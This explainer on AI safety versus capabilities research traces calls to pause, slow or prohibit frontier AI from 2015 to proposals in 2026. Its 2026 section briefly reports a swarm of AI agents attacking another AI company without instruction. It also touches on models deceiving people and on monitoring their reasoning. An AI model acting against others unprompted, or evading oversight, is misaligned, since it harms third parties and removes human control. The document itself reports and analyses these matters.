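# Do AI safety researchers want to stop or slow AI, and how does safety research differ from capabilities research?

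## What do safety research, capabilities research, a slowdown and a stop mean?

AI safety is research and policy work aimed at preventing artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It overlaps heavily with the field that builds AI, and many people in it think that future systems could escape human control. Newcomers who hear about this risk often ask whether the people worried about it want AI research stopped.

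For years, safety researchers usually did not ask anyone to stop AI research. They thought that the systems of the day were far from dangerous, and that the way to get safe AI was for people who cared about safety to work on it themselves. *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (Krakovna, 2015) relays a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who had reviewed the opinions of prominent AI researchers. Alexander wrote that sceptics kept making the same two points, that AI is nowhere near human level and that only an idiot would demand bans on AI research. He agreed with both and thought that the leaders of the "AI risk movement" did too. In his account, both sides wanted a few bright people to start working on the problem, without panic or bans.

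In its *AI FAQ* (2015), the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from powerful technology, said safety research should begin at once. It trusted AI researchers, describing them as "generally very responsible people" who would want to know about unsafe designs so that they could develop alternatives.

That answer contains three claims, and any of them could be wrong even if the others are right. Public records show whether safety researchers are asking for a stop. Measurements can show whether current systems are far from dangerous, but any answer goes out of date. Whether safety-minded people are best placed to make AI safe depends on their skills, their access to the systems and the pressures on them at work. The claims are still connected. In 2015, a large part of the reason for not wanting a ban was that dangerous AI seemed far away, so anyone who thinks it is now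 closer has to reconsider bans. Competition also gives people a reason to trust insiders. AISafety.info's *Would a slowdown in AI capabilities development decrease existential risk?* explains that many people worry that developers who slow down only improve the position of those who don't. People with that worry would rather keep the careful companies ahead.

### Safety research and capabilities research

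Safety research is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Capabilities research is work meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) divide safety research into four areas and relate them to a formula from ordinary risk analysis, Risk = Vulnerability × Exposure × Hazard. Robustness research helps systems withstand attackers and unusual situations, which lowers vulnerability. Monitoring research helps people spot misuse or hidden functions in a model, which lowers exposure. Alignment research aims to reduce the hazard itself, such as a system's tendency to be dishonest or seek power. Systemic safety research addresses the wider context in which a system operates, including malicious uses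 of AI, and can lower all three terms.

Ngo (2024), in *Defining alignment research*, explains that classifying research by its effects works badly because great research often turns out to be useful in areas nobody predicted, and because alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. A commenter under his post proposes classifying it by researchers' goals instead, partly because people usually state them. Ngo objects that training a new frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems at a given time) would then count as alignment research if the team did it so that others could study the model's alignment, even if the model were the most powerful AI yet. He also points out that most machine-learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research, since it improves performance on a narrow task and is unlikely to carry over to anything else.

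Purpose is an adequate first way to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, as long as it isn't confused with effect. The standard example is InstructGPT, which OpenAI made from its language model GPT-3. GPT-3 had learned to continue text, which is different from doing what a user asks. The researchers wanted to close that gap, and they described the work as alignment. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

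*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) found that labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT about 85% of the time. These preferences are evidence that InstructGPT was more useful, but they don't show that it had acquired any new knowledge or skill. Still, getting better-liked answers from a model less than a hundredth of the size makes work much cheaper, which is one of the goals of capabilities research. A gain in general ability that safety research produces as a side effect is called a capabilities externality, and AI Safety Book's *Safety and General Capabilities* warns safety researchers to watch for it.

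Capabilities research can also make models safer. More capable language models are better at avoiding harmful or unhelpful answers, according to AI Safety Book's *What is differential technological development*, so a team that only wants a stronger model may end up with a better-behaved one. The textbook adds that stronger reasoning may also make the model better at deceiving people. The forum post *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position isn’t discussed more* observes that people who build a question-answering system for profit want customers to trust its answers, so they have a commercial reason to remove impressive-sounding falsehoods.

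### Seven positions on speed

A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in how fast developers build more capable systems, whether by one company or many. A pause is a temporary halt to a defined activity, such as training models above a given size. A prohibition bans building a defined kind of system, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. The usual target is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. In 2026, people in the industry also began using "pacing" to mean deliberately setting the speed of frontier development, which can include slowing it.

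From fastest to slowest, the main positions are these:

| Position | What it would forbid | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Nothing; supporters want fewer obstacles | Nobody |
| Continue with safeguards | Training or releasing a model without the tests and protections that its abilities call for | Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable systems |
| Build the means to slow later | Nothing yet, except keeping large training runs secret from whoever tracks them | Frontier labs and owners of large data centres |
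| Slow now | Going faster than a chosen or agreed rate | One lab, or all of them |
| Pause for a fixed time | Training above a stated size until a stated date | Every developer able to train at that size |
| Prohibit until conditions are met | Building a defined kind of system before there is good evidence of safety | Every developer, often under a law or treaty |
| Prohibit for good | Building that kind of system at any time | Everyone |

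People can want fast AI progress and still care about safety. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists several arguments that fast progress is safer. One is that fast progress may be smoother. Another is that safety work may go best just before dangerous systems arrive, which leads to the odd strategy of getting as close to dangerous AI as possible, then stopping to do the safety work. A contributor to the forum discussion *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* wants a hands-off policy for now, because existing systems seem to pose no more risk than smartphones do, but favours liability rules once AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) get significantly better.

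Continuing with safeguards usually depends on capability thresholds. A developer defines a dangerous level of capability in advance and promises stronger protections once a model reaches it. Others doubt that these promises will be enough and want to build the means to slow development later. AISafety.info attributes a view of this kind to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that slowing now is probably good but that being able to slow at more dangerous levels of capability matters more. Slowing development requires knowing where it is happening, so the practical steps include tracking large pools of computing power.

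The words "slow" and "pause" cause a lot of confusion. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic, put off pre-training the company's next model by at least six weeks. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model picks up its basic abilities.) UA.News called this a pause in its headline, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Yet Amodei's own essay, quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), calls "stopping or pausing AI development" infeasible and undesirable. The two positions are consistent because delaying one company's next big training run is a far smaller step than halting AI development, and smaller research projects at Anthropic carried on.

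Conditional prohibition has a wide range of supporters. The start-up investor Geoff Ralston, in *Stop!* (2026), begs everyone who builds frontier AI to stop until there is clear evidence of safety. Four days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that developers would promise not to cross until researchers can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Both proposals would have developers stop at a line until a condition is met. But Ralston draws the line at today's frontier, while Pachocki left the first limit unspecified, so it could forbid a great deal or almost nothing.

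Hardly anyone in these debates wants to rule out advanced AI forever. According to AISafety.info, most people who favour a slowdown want artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work) once someone knows how to build it safely.

People also hold several positions in sequence, so asking only whether someone supports a pause can miss most of what they think. Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a negotiated international slowdown. If China refuses, he would have American developers resume, as slowly as they can without losing to China.

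Most of these proposals concern frontier training and leave ordinary AI research and use alone. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) limits its proposed six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, which very few developers could do. The institute did not want a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor whom the institute consulted on the letter, had to correct people who took it for a ban on AI research (quoted in Sharma, 2025). Ralston would keep specialised systems such as self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and he wants people to make more use of existing models.

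The boundaries between these terms are less clear. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a plan from a group of academics for a halt of perhaps ten years, during which manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones. Everyday use would continue, but Wesley Holliday, who co-wrote the plan, says the new chips could be set up to run only approved models, which would require someone to approve them. Lifland's phrase "AI R&D" also covers more than giant training runs.

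### Who counts as a safety researcher

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ safety teams alongside the people who make their models more capable. Independent evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and some governments have institutes that do similar work. University researchers also study safety, usually with much less computing power than the labs have. Non-profit research groups, such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, work on safety without selling a frontier model. Campaign groups try to change laws and public opinion. PauseAI, for instance, wants an international pause enforced by treaty.

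The same people often appear together. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) is a safety paper about monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer. Of its 41 authors, 22 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic and six at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The 41 include Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Krakovna, who passed on the no-bans answer in 2015 and was at Google DeepMind by 2025. They also include Pachocki, who leads the research that makes OpenAI's models more capable, so one could reasonably call him a safety researcher or decline to.

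The field has no widely accepted standard for what counts as AI safety research, according to *How we define AI safety tools* from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University. To count safety papers, ETO defined it as research that helps AI systems do what they are meant to do "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This includes work on explaining a model's decisions and on bias, such as studies of unfair credit scoring. It excludes general improvements in accuracy or efficiency and most public-policy research, so someone who drafts a treaty to halt frontier training probably wouldn't count as a safety researcher.

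Who counts as a safety researcher can change the answer to whether safety researchers want to slow or stop AI. Some researchers who work on bias and other present-day harms sharply criticised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, because they thought it drew attention to speculative risks and away from damage that AI companies were already doing. Including them will probably show less support for that pause than counting only people who worry about losing control of AI. Counting lab employees raises a different problem, since their employers make money from the systems that a pause would delay.

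Published work is an incomplete guide to what the field wants. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 safety experts because many opinions in the field exist only in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations at labs and shared offices.

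## Did AI safety researchers call for slowing or stopping AI before 2026?

Some did, but hardly anyone in the field publicly called for a slowdown before the end of 2022. Such calls were common between March 2023 and the end of 2025, and ranged from a six-month pause on one kind of training to a permanent worldwide ban.

### The years of not asking

Holding back dangerous technology was part of the field's thinking from early on. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* that how people handle technologies such as machine intelligence may determine whether humanity has a future. The paper introduced the idea of differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones so that the protection arrives first. AI safety researchers mostly tried to speed up safety research and rarely tried to slow AI development.

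The Future of Life Institute published an open letter on robust and beneficial AI in January 2015. Its signers, who included DeepMind's founders, wanted more research into making AI systems reliable and good for society. They did not ask anyone to build AI more slowly.

People who worried about AI founded some of the companies that build it. Shane Legg, who had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, started DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis has suggested that when AI gets close to superintelligence, it might be best to stop improving the systems for a while and study them in detail. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit in December 2015, and warned that human-level AI could do a lot of damage in the wrong hands or if badly designed. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 and presented it as an even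 more careful lab. Whether this made AI safer is disputed, but it meant that safety researchers who campaigned against AI companies would be opposing friends and colleagues.

In 2022, Scott Alexander asked why people who thought AI might end the world did not treat AI companies as environmentalists treat oil companies. AI Impacts summarises his reasons. A campaign by safety advocates would mostly slow down the American companies that listen to them, letting more reckless developers take the lead. Persuading the whole world to slow down together looked extremely hard, particularly with China. AI companies were also on good terms with the safety community, which helped get safety taken seriously inside them. To illustrate the worry about reckless developers, Alexander asked whether readers would rather OpenAI got superintelligence in 2040 or Facebook got it in 2044, dates he admitted were made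 up. He granted that a much longer delay could change the answer.

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay that December, thought her colleagues had dismissed slowing AI too quickly. She did not claim to know it was right, but her first guess was a strong "probably", and she wanted people to think it through before rejecting it. She was most bothered that people who had cheerfully spent years trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence considered it unrealistic to coordinate a lot of humans.

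Grace thought part of the trouble was that people who heard "slow down AI" pictured either terrorism or a utopian agreement among all the world's governments. She meant something much broader, including a general drop in speed (if funding fell, for example), a shift of people and money from riskier projects to other ones, and a halt to certain kinds of work until there was strong confidence in their safety. The halt would be permanent for any systems that turned out to be inherently unsafe. Her practical steps were fairly ordinary, such as persuading chip makers and funders to stop helping, or getting labs to publish less of the research that helps their rivals.

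She also denied that restraint would be unusual. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Almost nobody pursues human cloning, even though no worldwide treaty bans it. Some of the field's reasons struck her as personal. A person who expects AI to bring very long and happy lives may not want to die just before it arrives, and people who love technology dislike siding with the Luddites. She based this on her own conversations and warned that other parts of the community might differ.

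Some readers who shared her fear of AI replied that safety advocates should gather stronger evidence before asking for a slowdown, because most policymakers and AI researchers still found the danger too speculative to act on. But the mood was already changing. OpenAI had released ChatGPT three weeks before the essay came out, and GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023.

### The pause letter and the extinction statement

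The Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) eight days after GPT-4's release, and newspapers covered it a week later. The institute called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the labs did not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

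The institute wanted labs and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, so that any system built under them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Outside experts would check compliance. Meanwhile, AI researchers would work on making existing systems more accurate, easier to understand and more trustworthy. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. It quoted OpenAI, which had written that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit the growth of computing power, and said that this point had arrived.

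That is a lot to finish in six months, and nobody knew how to make a large language model "safe beyond a reasonable doubt." The institute had asked for "at least" six months, so a strict reader could take the letter as a request for a much longer halt. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter also contained no method of verification, so a lab that stopped could not have known whether its rivals had stopped too.

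Many of the signers were not safety researchers, but some of the best-known AI scientists signed. The Decoder lists the language-model critic Gary Marcus, Stuart Russell and three DeepMind researchers, along with businessmen such as Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, also signed, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* from Mila, the Quebec research institute he founded. The letter eventually collected more than 31,000 signatures.

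No leading lab stopped training, and no government imposed a moratorium. In July 2023 Musk announced his own frontier lab, xAI, and several companies later built models far stronger than GPT-4.

The letter was later used against the people it was supposed to help. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a blogger says that for years opponents used it to mock anyone who said that advanced AI might be dangerous, as though everyone with that worry had wanted a pause in 2023 and still wanted one. The blogger says that this is usually untrue. The blogger had thought the letter deeply flawed and declined to sign it, but was glad at first that it existed, and later came to see that reaction as a mistake. This is one person's recollection, but it explains why some researchers who fear AI are touchy about the word "pause".

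Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for a slowdown or any particular law. According to its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the centre aimed to "open up discussion" because people found it hard to voice their most serious concerns.

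Because the statement made no request, people who disagreed about speed could sign it together. Bengio and Russell signed again, and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, joined them. So did Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, whose companies were all training frontier models. No leader from Meta signed. The chief executives' signatures are good evidence that they thought extinction a risk worth taking seriously, or at least were willing to say so, but not that any of them wanted to go slower.

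Governments responded to the general alarm of that year, though it's hard to say how much the statement influenced them. In November 2023 the British government held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. They agreed to study the risks together but did not agree to slow AI development.

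### Calls to shut it down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had worked on AI alignment for about two decades, refused to sign the pause letter because it asked for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, written for *TIME*, Yudkowsky (2023) said that he respected the signers and that a six-month pause would be better than nothing. But he thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long as the more than 60 years between the first idea of AI and the systems of 2023. People in most fields learn from their failures, but he thought a failure with superhuman AI would leave nobody alive to do so.

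Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the big clusters of AI chips and track every such chip sold. They would also cap the computing power anyone could use for training, and keep lowering the cap as algorithms became more efficient. His proposal for enforcement drew the most attention. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wanted other states to be willing to destroy it from the air, and he wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

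People already inclined to worry about AI disagreed about Yudkowsky's essay in an Effective Altruism Forum thread, also titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. Some defended him, arguing that if AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, it is consistent to treat it as states treat nuclear proliferation, and that he was being frank about what that involves. One commenter thought the plan might make sense for somebody who was 99% sure of doom, but called it "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the chance below 20%. Another feared that it would make the field lose credibility with people who cared about alignment but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. One commenter reported that the essay had come up at a White House press briefing, but no government took up the proposal.

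Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), changed course at about the same time. It had been one of the earliest groups to do technical alignment research, but its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that its new top priority was public communication and policy change. MIRI had grown more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to halt frontier development "for a very long time".

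In its strategy update, MIRI sets conditions for ending the halt. Humanity's understanding of such systems must improve drastically, with good reason to trust that understanding, and security must be good enough to keep the systems away from malicious or careless people. In its communications plan, MIRI adds that never building smarter-than-human AI would be tragic, and that it wants humanity to build it once people know how to do so safely.

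In the same plan, MIRI explains why it chose to be so blunt. It expected the usual political bargaining to make any serious bill useless, so it wanted policymakers to understand the whole danger before they started bargaining. In the meantime, it made the smaller request that labs and governments build an "off-switch", meaning the international rules, controls on computing power and procedures they would need to halt dangerous development if they later decided to. MIRI also claimed that many people at more diplomatic organisations agreed with it in private but gave a watered-down version in public. If that is right, published statements understate how many people in the field wanted a halt. But MIRI named nobody, and groups usually like to think that others privately agree with them.

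Campaigners also called for slowing or stopping AI, though most of them were not researchers. PauseAI started in 2023 and wants a pause that could end once experts know how to build powerful AI safely. Some people who favour a pause have kept away from the organisation. They objected, for instance, to a proposal on its website to require approval for training runs above a size such as one billion parameters. That limit is below the size of the smallest InstructGPT model and would cover a great many harmless models.

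Stop AI wants a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence because, it argues, no experiment can show that a smarter-than-human system will stay safe forever. No technology could meet that standard, since experiments don't prove permanent safety for aeroplanes or medicines either. Stop AI would presumably reply that an aeroplane crash doesn't kill everyone, whereas a failure of such a system could.

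Stop AI's demands also cover existing systems. It wants governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, starting with those that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, and then to lower the limit to 10¹² operations. The lower limit looks like a mistake. Stop AI justifies it by comparison with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose power it gives as 80 teraflops. But teraflops measure speed, in trillions of operations per second, while a training limit applies to the total number of operations. An ordinary laptop can perform 10¹² operations in seconds, so the limit would outlaw nearly every neural network in use. Stop AI also wants to ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to staff a new federal agency only with people who believe that controlling AGI is impossible.

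The two groups use different methods as well. Stop AI practises civil disobedience, such as blocking the entrances of AI companies, and promises never to turn violent. It hopes to recruit 3.5% of the population, a figure from research on peaceful campaigns against governments, which may or may not apply to campaigns against a technology. The difference in the groups' final aims has little practical effect for now. A commenter on a later forum post wrote that PauseAI considers both organisations to be on the same team, since they would disagree only about what to do after winning a moratorium, which they had not done by the end of 2025.

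### The Superintelligence Statement

On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released another, much shorter appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, as Bloomberg reported in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement calls for a ban on building superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the idea has "strong public buy-in".

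The prohibition would stay in place unless there were both a scientific consensus that superintelligence would be safe and public buy-in. The text leaves open how broad the consensus must be, who would measure it, and whether public buy-in means a vote, a poll or something else.

The statement is stronger than the 2023 letter in one way, because a prohibition with conditions could last for decades. But the letter would have stopped the labs' next big training runs, whereas the statement would forbid a kind of system that did not exist yet. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* points out that the statement's loudest critics did not expect superintelligence within the next few years. If they were right, a sensible version of the ban would hardly affect AI development during that time.

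Its supporters disagreed about what they had signed. Russell called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, in Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (posted in 2026), the institute's press release for the launch. Another signer, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The wording allows both readings, because whether a rule that forbids something until it is safe seems like a ban or a safety standard depends on whether the reader expects it ever to be safe.

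The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Russell, as well as Prince Harry, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. About 32,000 people had signed soon after the launch, and the institute has since reported more than 134,000 signatures. These totals are evidence of public support but not much evidence of what safety researchers think, because researchers would make up a tiny part of any list that long.

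The institute published a poll alongside the statement. Hardin reports that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll result doesn't support that conclusion, because a person can dislike unregulated development and still want their country to win the race, and some of the 95% may have had no opinion.

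### Tegmark's two camps

A few days after the launch, Tegmark (2025) wrote in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* that the statement had revealed how people who identify with AI safety had been splitting into two camps. He says Camp A thinks that superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, China or weak regulation, so its own company or country should build it first, and safely. Camp B thinks that nobody should race to build it, because the result could be uncontrollable or could end in tyranny or extinction. According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B tends to favour binding standards like those for medicines, which companies may not sell until independent experts have approved them.

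People from both camps had signed the extinction statement in 2023. In 2025 Tegmark offered the new statement to the head of every American frontier lab, and none of them signed. He did not take this as proof that everyone at the labs disagreed with him, since someone at a leading company had told him he would have signed if he hadn't been afraid for his career. Tegmark invited other employees to promise to sign if a certain number of colleagues did too. A commenter who appears to work at OpenAI disagreed with the statement but doubted that any colleague would suffer for signing it. Someone else replied that employees might be thinking about how their company would treat them in later years.

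Several people objected to Tegmark's division into only two camps. One described a third group, unsure whether anyone can align superintelligence during a race and equally unsure whether anyone can stop the race, who therefore want both efforts to have enough money and people. Another called this group "fake" and said that nearly everyone who claims to belong to it is really supporting the race. Neither had any data, but a third commenter in the same discussion, who did not obviously fit either camp, described working on both efforts. That person expected attempts at a ban to fail, and so worked on alignment in case the racers could still be made safe, while helping the campaign for a ban wherever it had a chance.

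Camp B also groups people who never want superintelligence with people who want it once it is safe. Some commenters said this makes no difference yet, because both groups would recommend the same things today. Another was less sure, because people who hope to build superintelligence eventually would not support steps that might permanently prevent it.

The complaint about vagueness was more damaging. The commenter who appears to work at OpenAI noted that there is no agreed definition of superintelligence, and no agreed way to tell work on superintelligence from work on AI in general. This person feared that a prohibition under those conditions would drive companies and governments to develop AI in secret, which would be terrible for safety. The institute's own texts partly support the complaint, because they define superintelligence differently. The Future of Life Institute statement comes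 with a definition of superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release, Hardin defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" such tasks, so a ban based on that definition could take effect years earlier.

Tegmark answered that he had left the terms loose on purpose. He said people first agreed that they wanted to outlaw child pornography, and lawyers later worked out who counts as a child. This is a fair defence of signing a statement of principle, but it answers the OpenAI commenter's worry less well. Lawyers can set an age, but nobody knows in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence.

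*New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence* reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball also objected, arguing that a ban would need a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which would be worse than what the ban was meant to prevent. He said he would have kept quiet if the statement had simply opposed superintelligence forever. He objected to the words "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research would continue under such a rule. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed the statement, because he had thought the clause was a concession to people like Ball. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, sided with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter, and with the White House taking that view, a US ban was not close.

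The next month, MIRI's policy researchers supplied some of the missing detail. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed a deal for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the size of training runs and ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating on the deal harder to detect, while people kept access to existing, safe AI applications. Because the two countries don't trust each other, much of the plan covers how each could check the other's compliance. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

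## What slowdowns and stops were proposed in 2026?

In 2026 the heads of frontier labs began proposing slowdowns themselves. Most of their proposals would slow all the leading developers together, through a law or an agreement, while letting them keep building more capable AI. People outside the labs made the stricter proposals, for a ten-year pause or an immediate stop.

In July, employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), whose title became a common phrase in the year's debate. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) proposed a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and on 30 November he added five principles for American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). At OpenAI, Pachocki proposed shared limits for developers in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for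 limits on superintelligence in *People must remain in control of the future*.

| Proposal | Date | What it would slow or stop | Who would enforce it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pacing the Frontier* | July | Nothing yet; the signers want the tools to slow automated AI development | Nobody yet; the signers want US support for an international effort | Nothing to end |
| Amodei's three steps | 12 September | The rate at which frontier models gain abilities | Companies and governments would agree on limits, and evaluators inside the labs would check them | No fixed end |
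| "Hardwired" pause, by Fithian, Holliday and others | October | Training of new frontier models | Chip makers, by changing what they produce | About ten years passing |
| Ralston's stop | 18 November | All building of frontier AI | Developers themselves | Clear evidence of safety |
| Pachocki's common limits | 22 November | Progress past an agreed level | Undecided | A milestone in understanding and monitoring AI |
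| Amodei's five principles | 30 November | Using a new model to build the next one; training or releasing unsafe models | US authorities | 60 to 90 days for the wait, unless an agency extends it; adequate safeguards for a blocked model |
| Altman and Brockman's evolving limits | 30 November | Building superintelligence too far above people | Undecided | Limits rise as safety methods and human abilities improve |

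### The employees' request

*Pacing the Frontier* has 1,386 signatories, all employees of frontier AI companies. Senior signatories include Pachocki, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Two chief executives also signed, Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. No head of an American frontier lab had signed the superintelligence statement nine months earlier.

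The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. This request was easier to accept because they did not ask anyone to slow down. They wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Society may then need more time. But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone at once.

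The signers did not list the tools, which would presumably include a way for one country to check how much computing power another is using for training, and an agreement on how to respond to cheating. Such tools would be close to the "off-switch" that MIRI requested in 2024.

Some signers went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to slow it down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, was more restrained, saying he signed because the statement would help everyone see that coordination might become necessary. He wanted labs to start designing mechanisms for coordination before the government got involved. Sutskever warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse. Signing *Pacing the Frontier* is therefore good evidence that someone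 wants the option of a slowdown, but only weak evidence that they would use it today.

### Amodei's three steps

By September Amodei was arguing that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He had come to this view because AI had begun to speed up AI development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer without being told to. Companies could continue training under his proposal, but they would take enough time to align and protect their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

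As Amodei's first step, each frontier lab would admit a team of independent evaluators, for instance from METR, and give them roughly the access that an employee has. According to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), they would have desks in the office, entry badges, company computers and the right to talk to staff directly. The evaluators could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not a finding just because it was unflattering. Amodei took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors alongside a bank's employees.

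Without evaluators of this kind, the later steps would rest on trust, as the 2023 pause letter did.

In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Regulators may treat rivals that agree to hold back their products as a cartel, so Amodei wants the US government to grant an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies "can and should voluntarily work together to set standards" before new laws are in place.

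The third step brings in authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei suggests a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Infobae reports that he compares this limit to the SALT treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear missiles, and thinks it is barely possible. It would be harder to verify than a missile treaty, because satellites could count missile silos but can't show what the computers inside a data centre are doing.

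Amodei also wants to stop China from catching up while American companies slow down. According to The Indian Express, he supports restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of models, and measures against unauthorised distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He hoped that pacing could gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV, gives his estimate that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only democratic countries slowed down, a delay of a year or two would use up that lead, so the plan needs either China's cooperation or controls that slow China as well.

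Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else. Infobae points out that this only commits Anthropic to letting others watch, and that every part of the plan that would slow the company down depended on other people. Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Amodei's rivals Altman, Musk and Hassabis all quickly expressed support, and that Altman promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI.

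The promise has proved hard to keep in full. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that labs are letting evaluators in but not showing them everything an employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. This could weaken the rest of the plan, since an evaluator who can't see a training run can't tell a rival whether the run has slowed.

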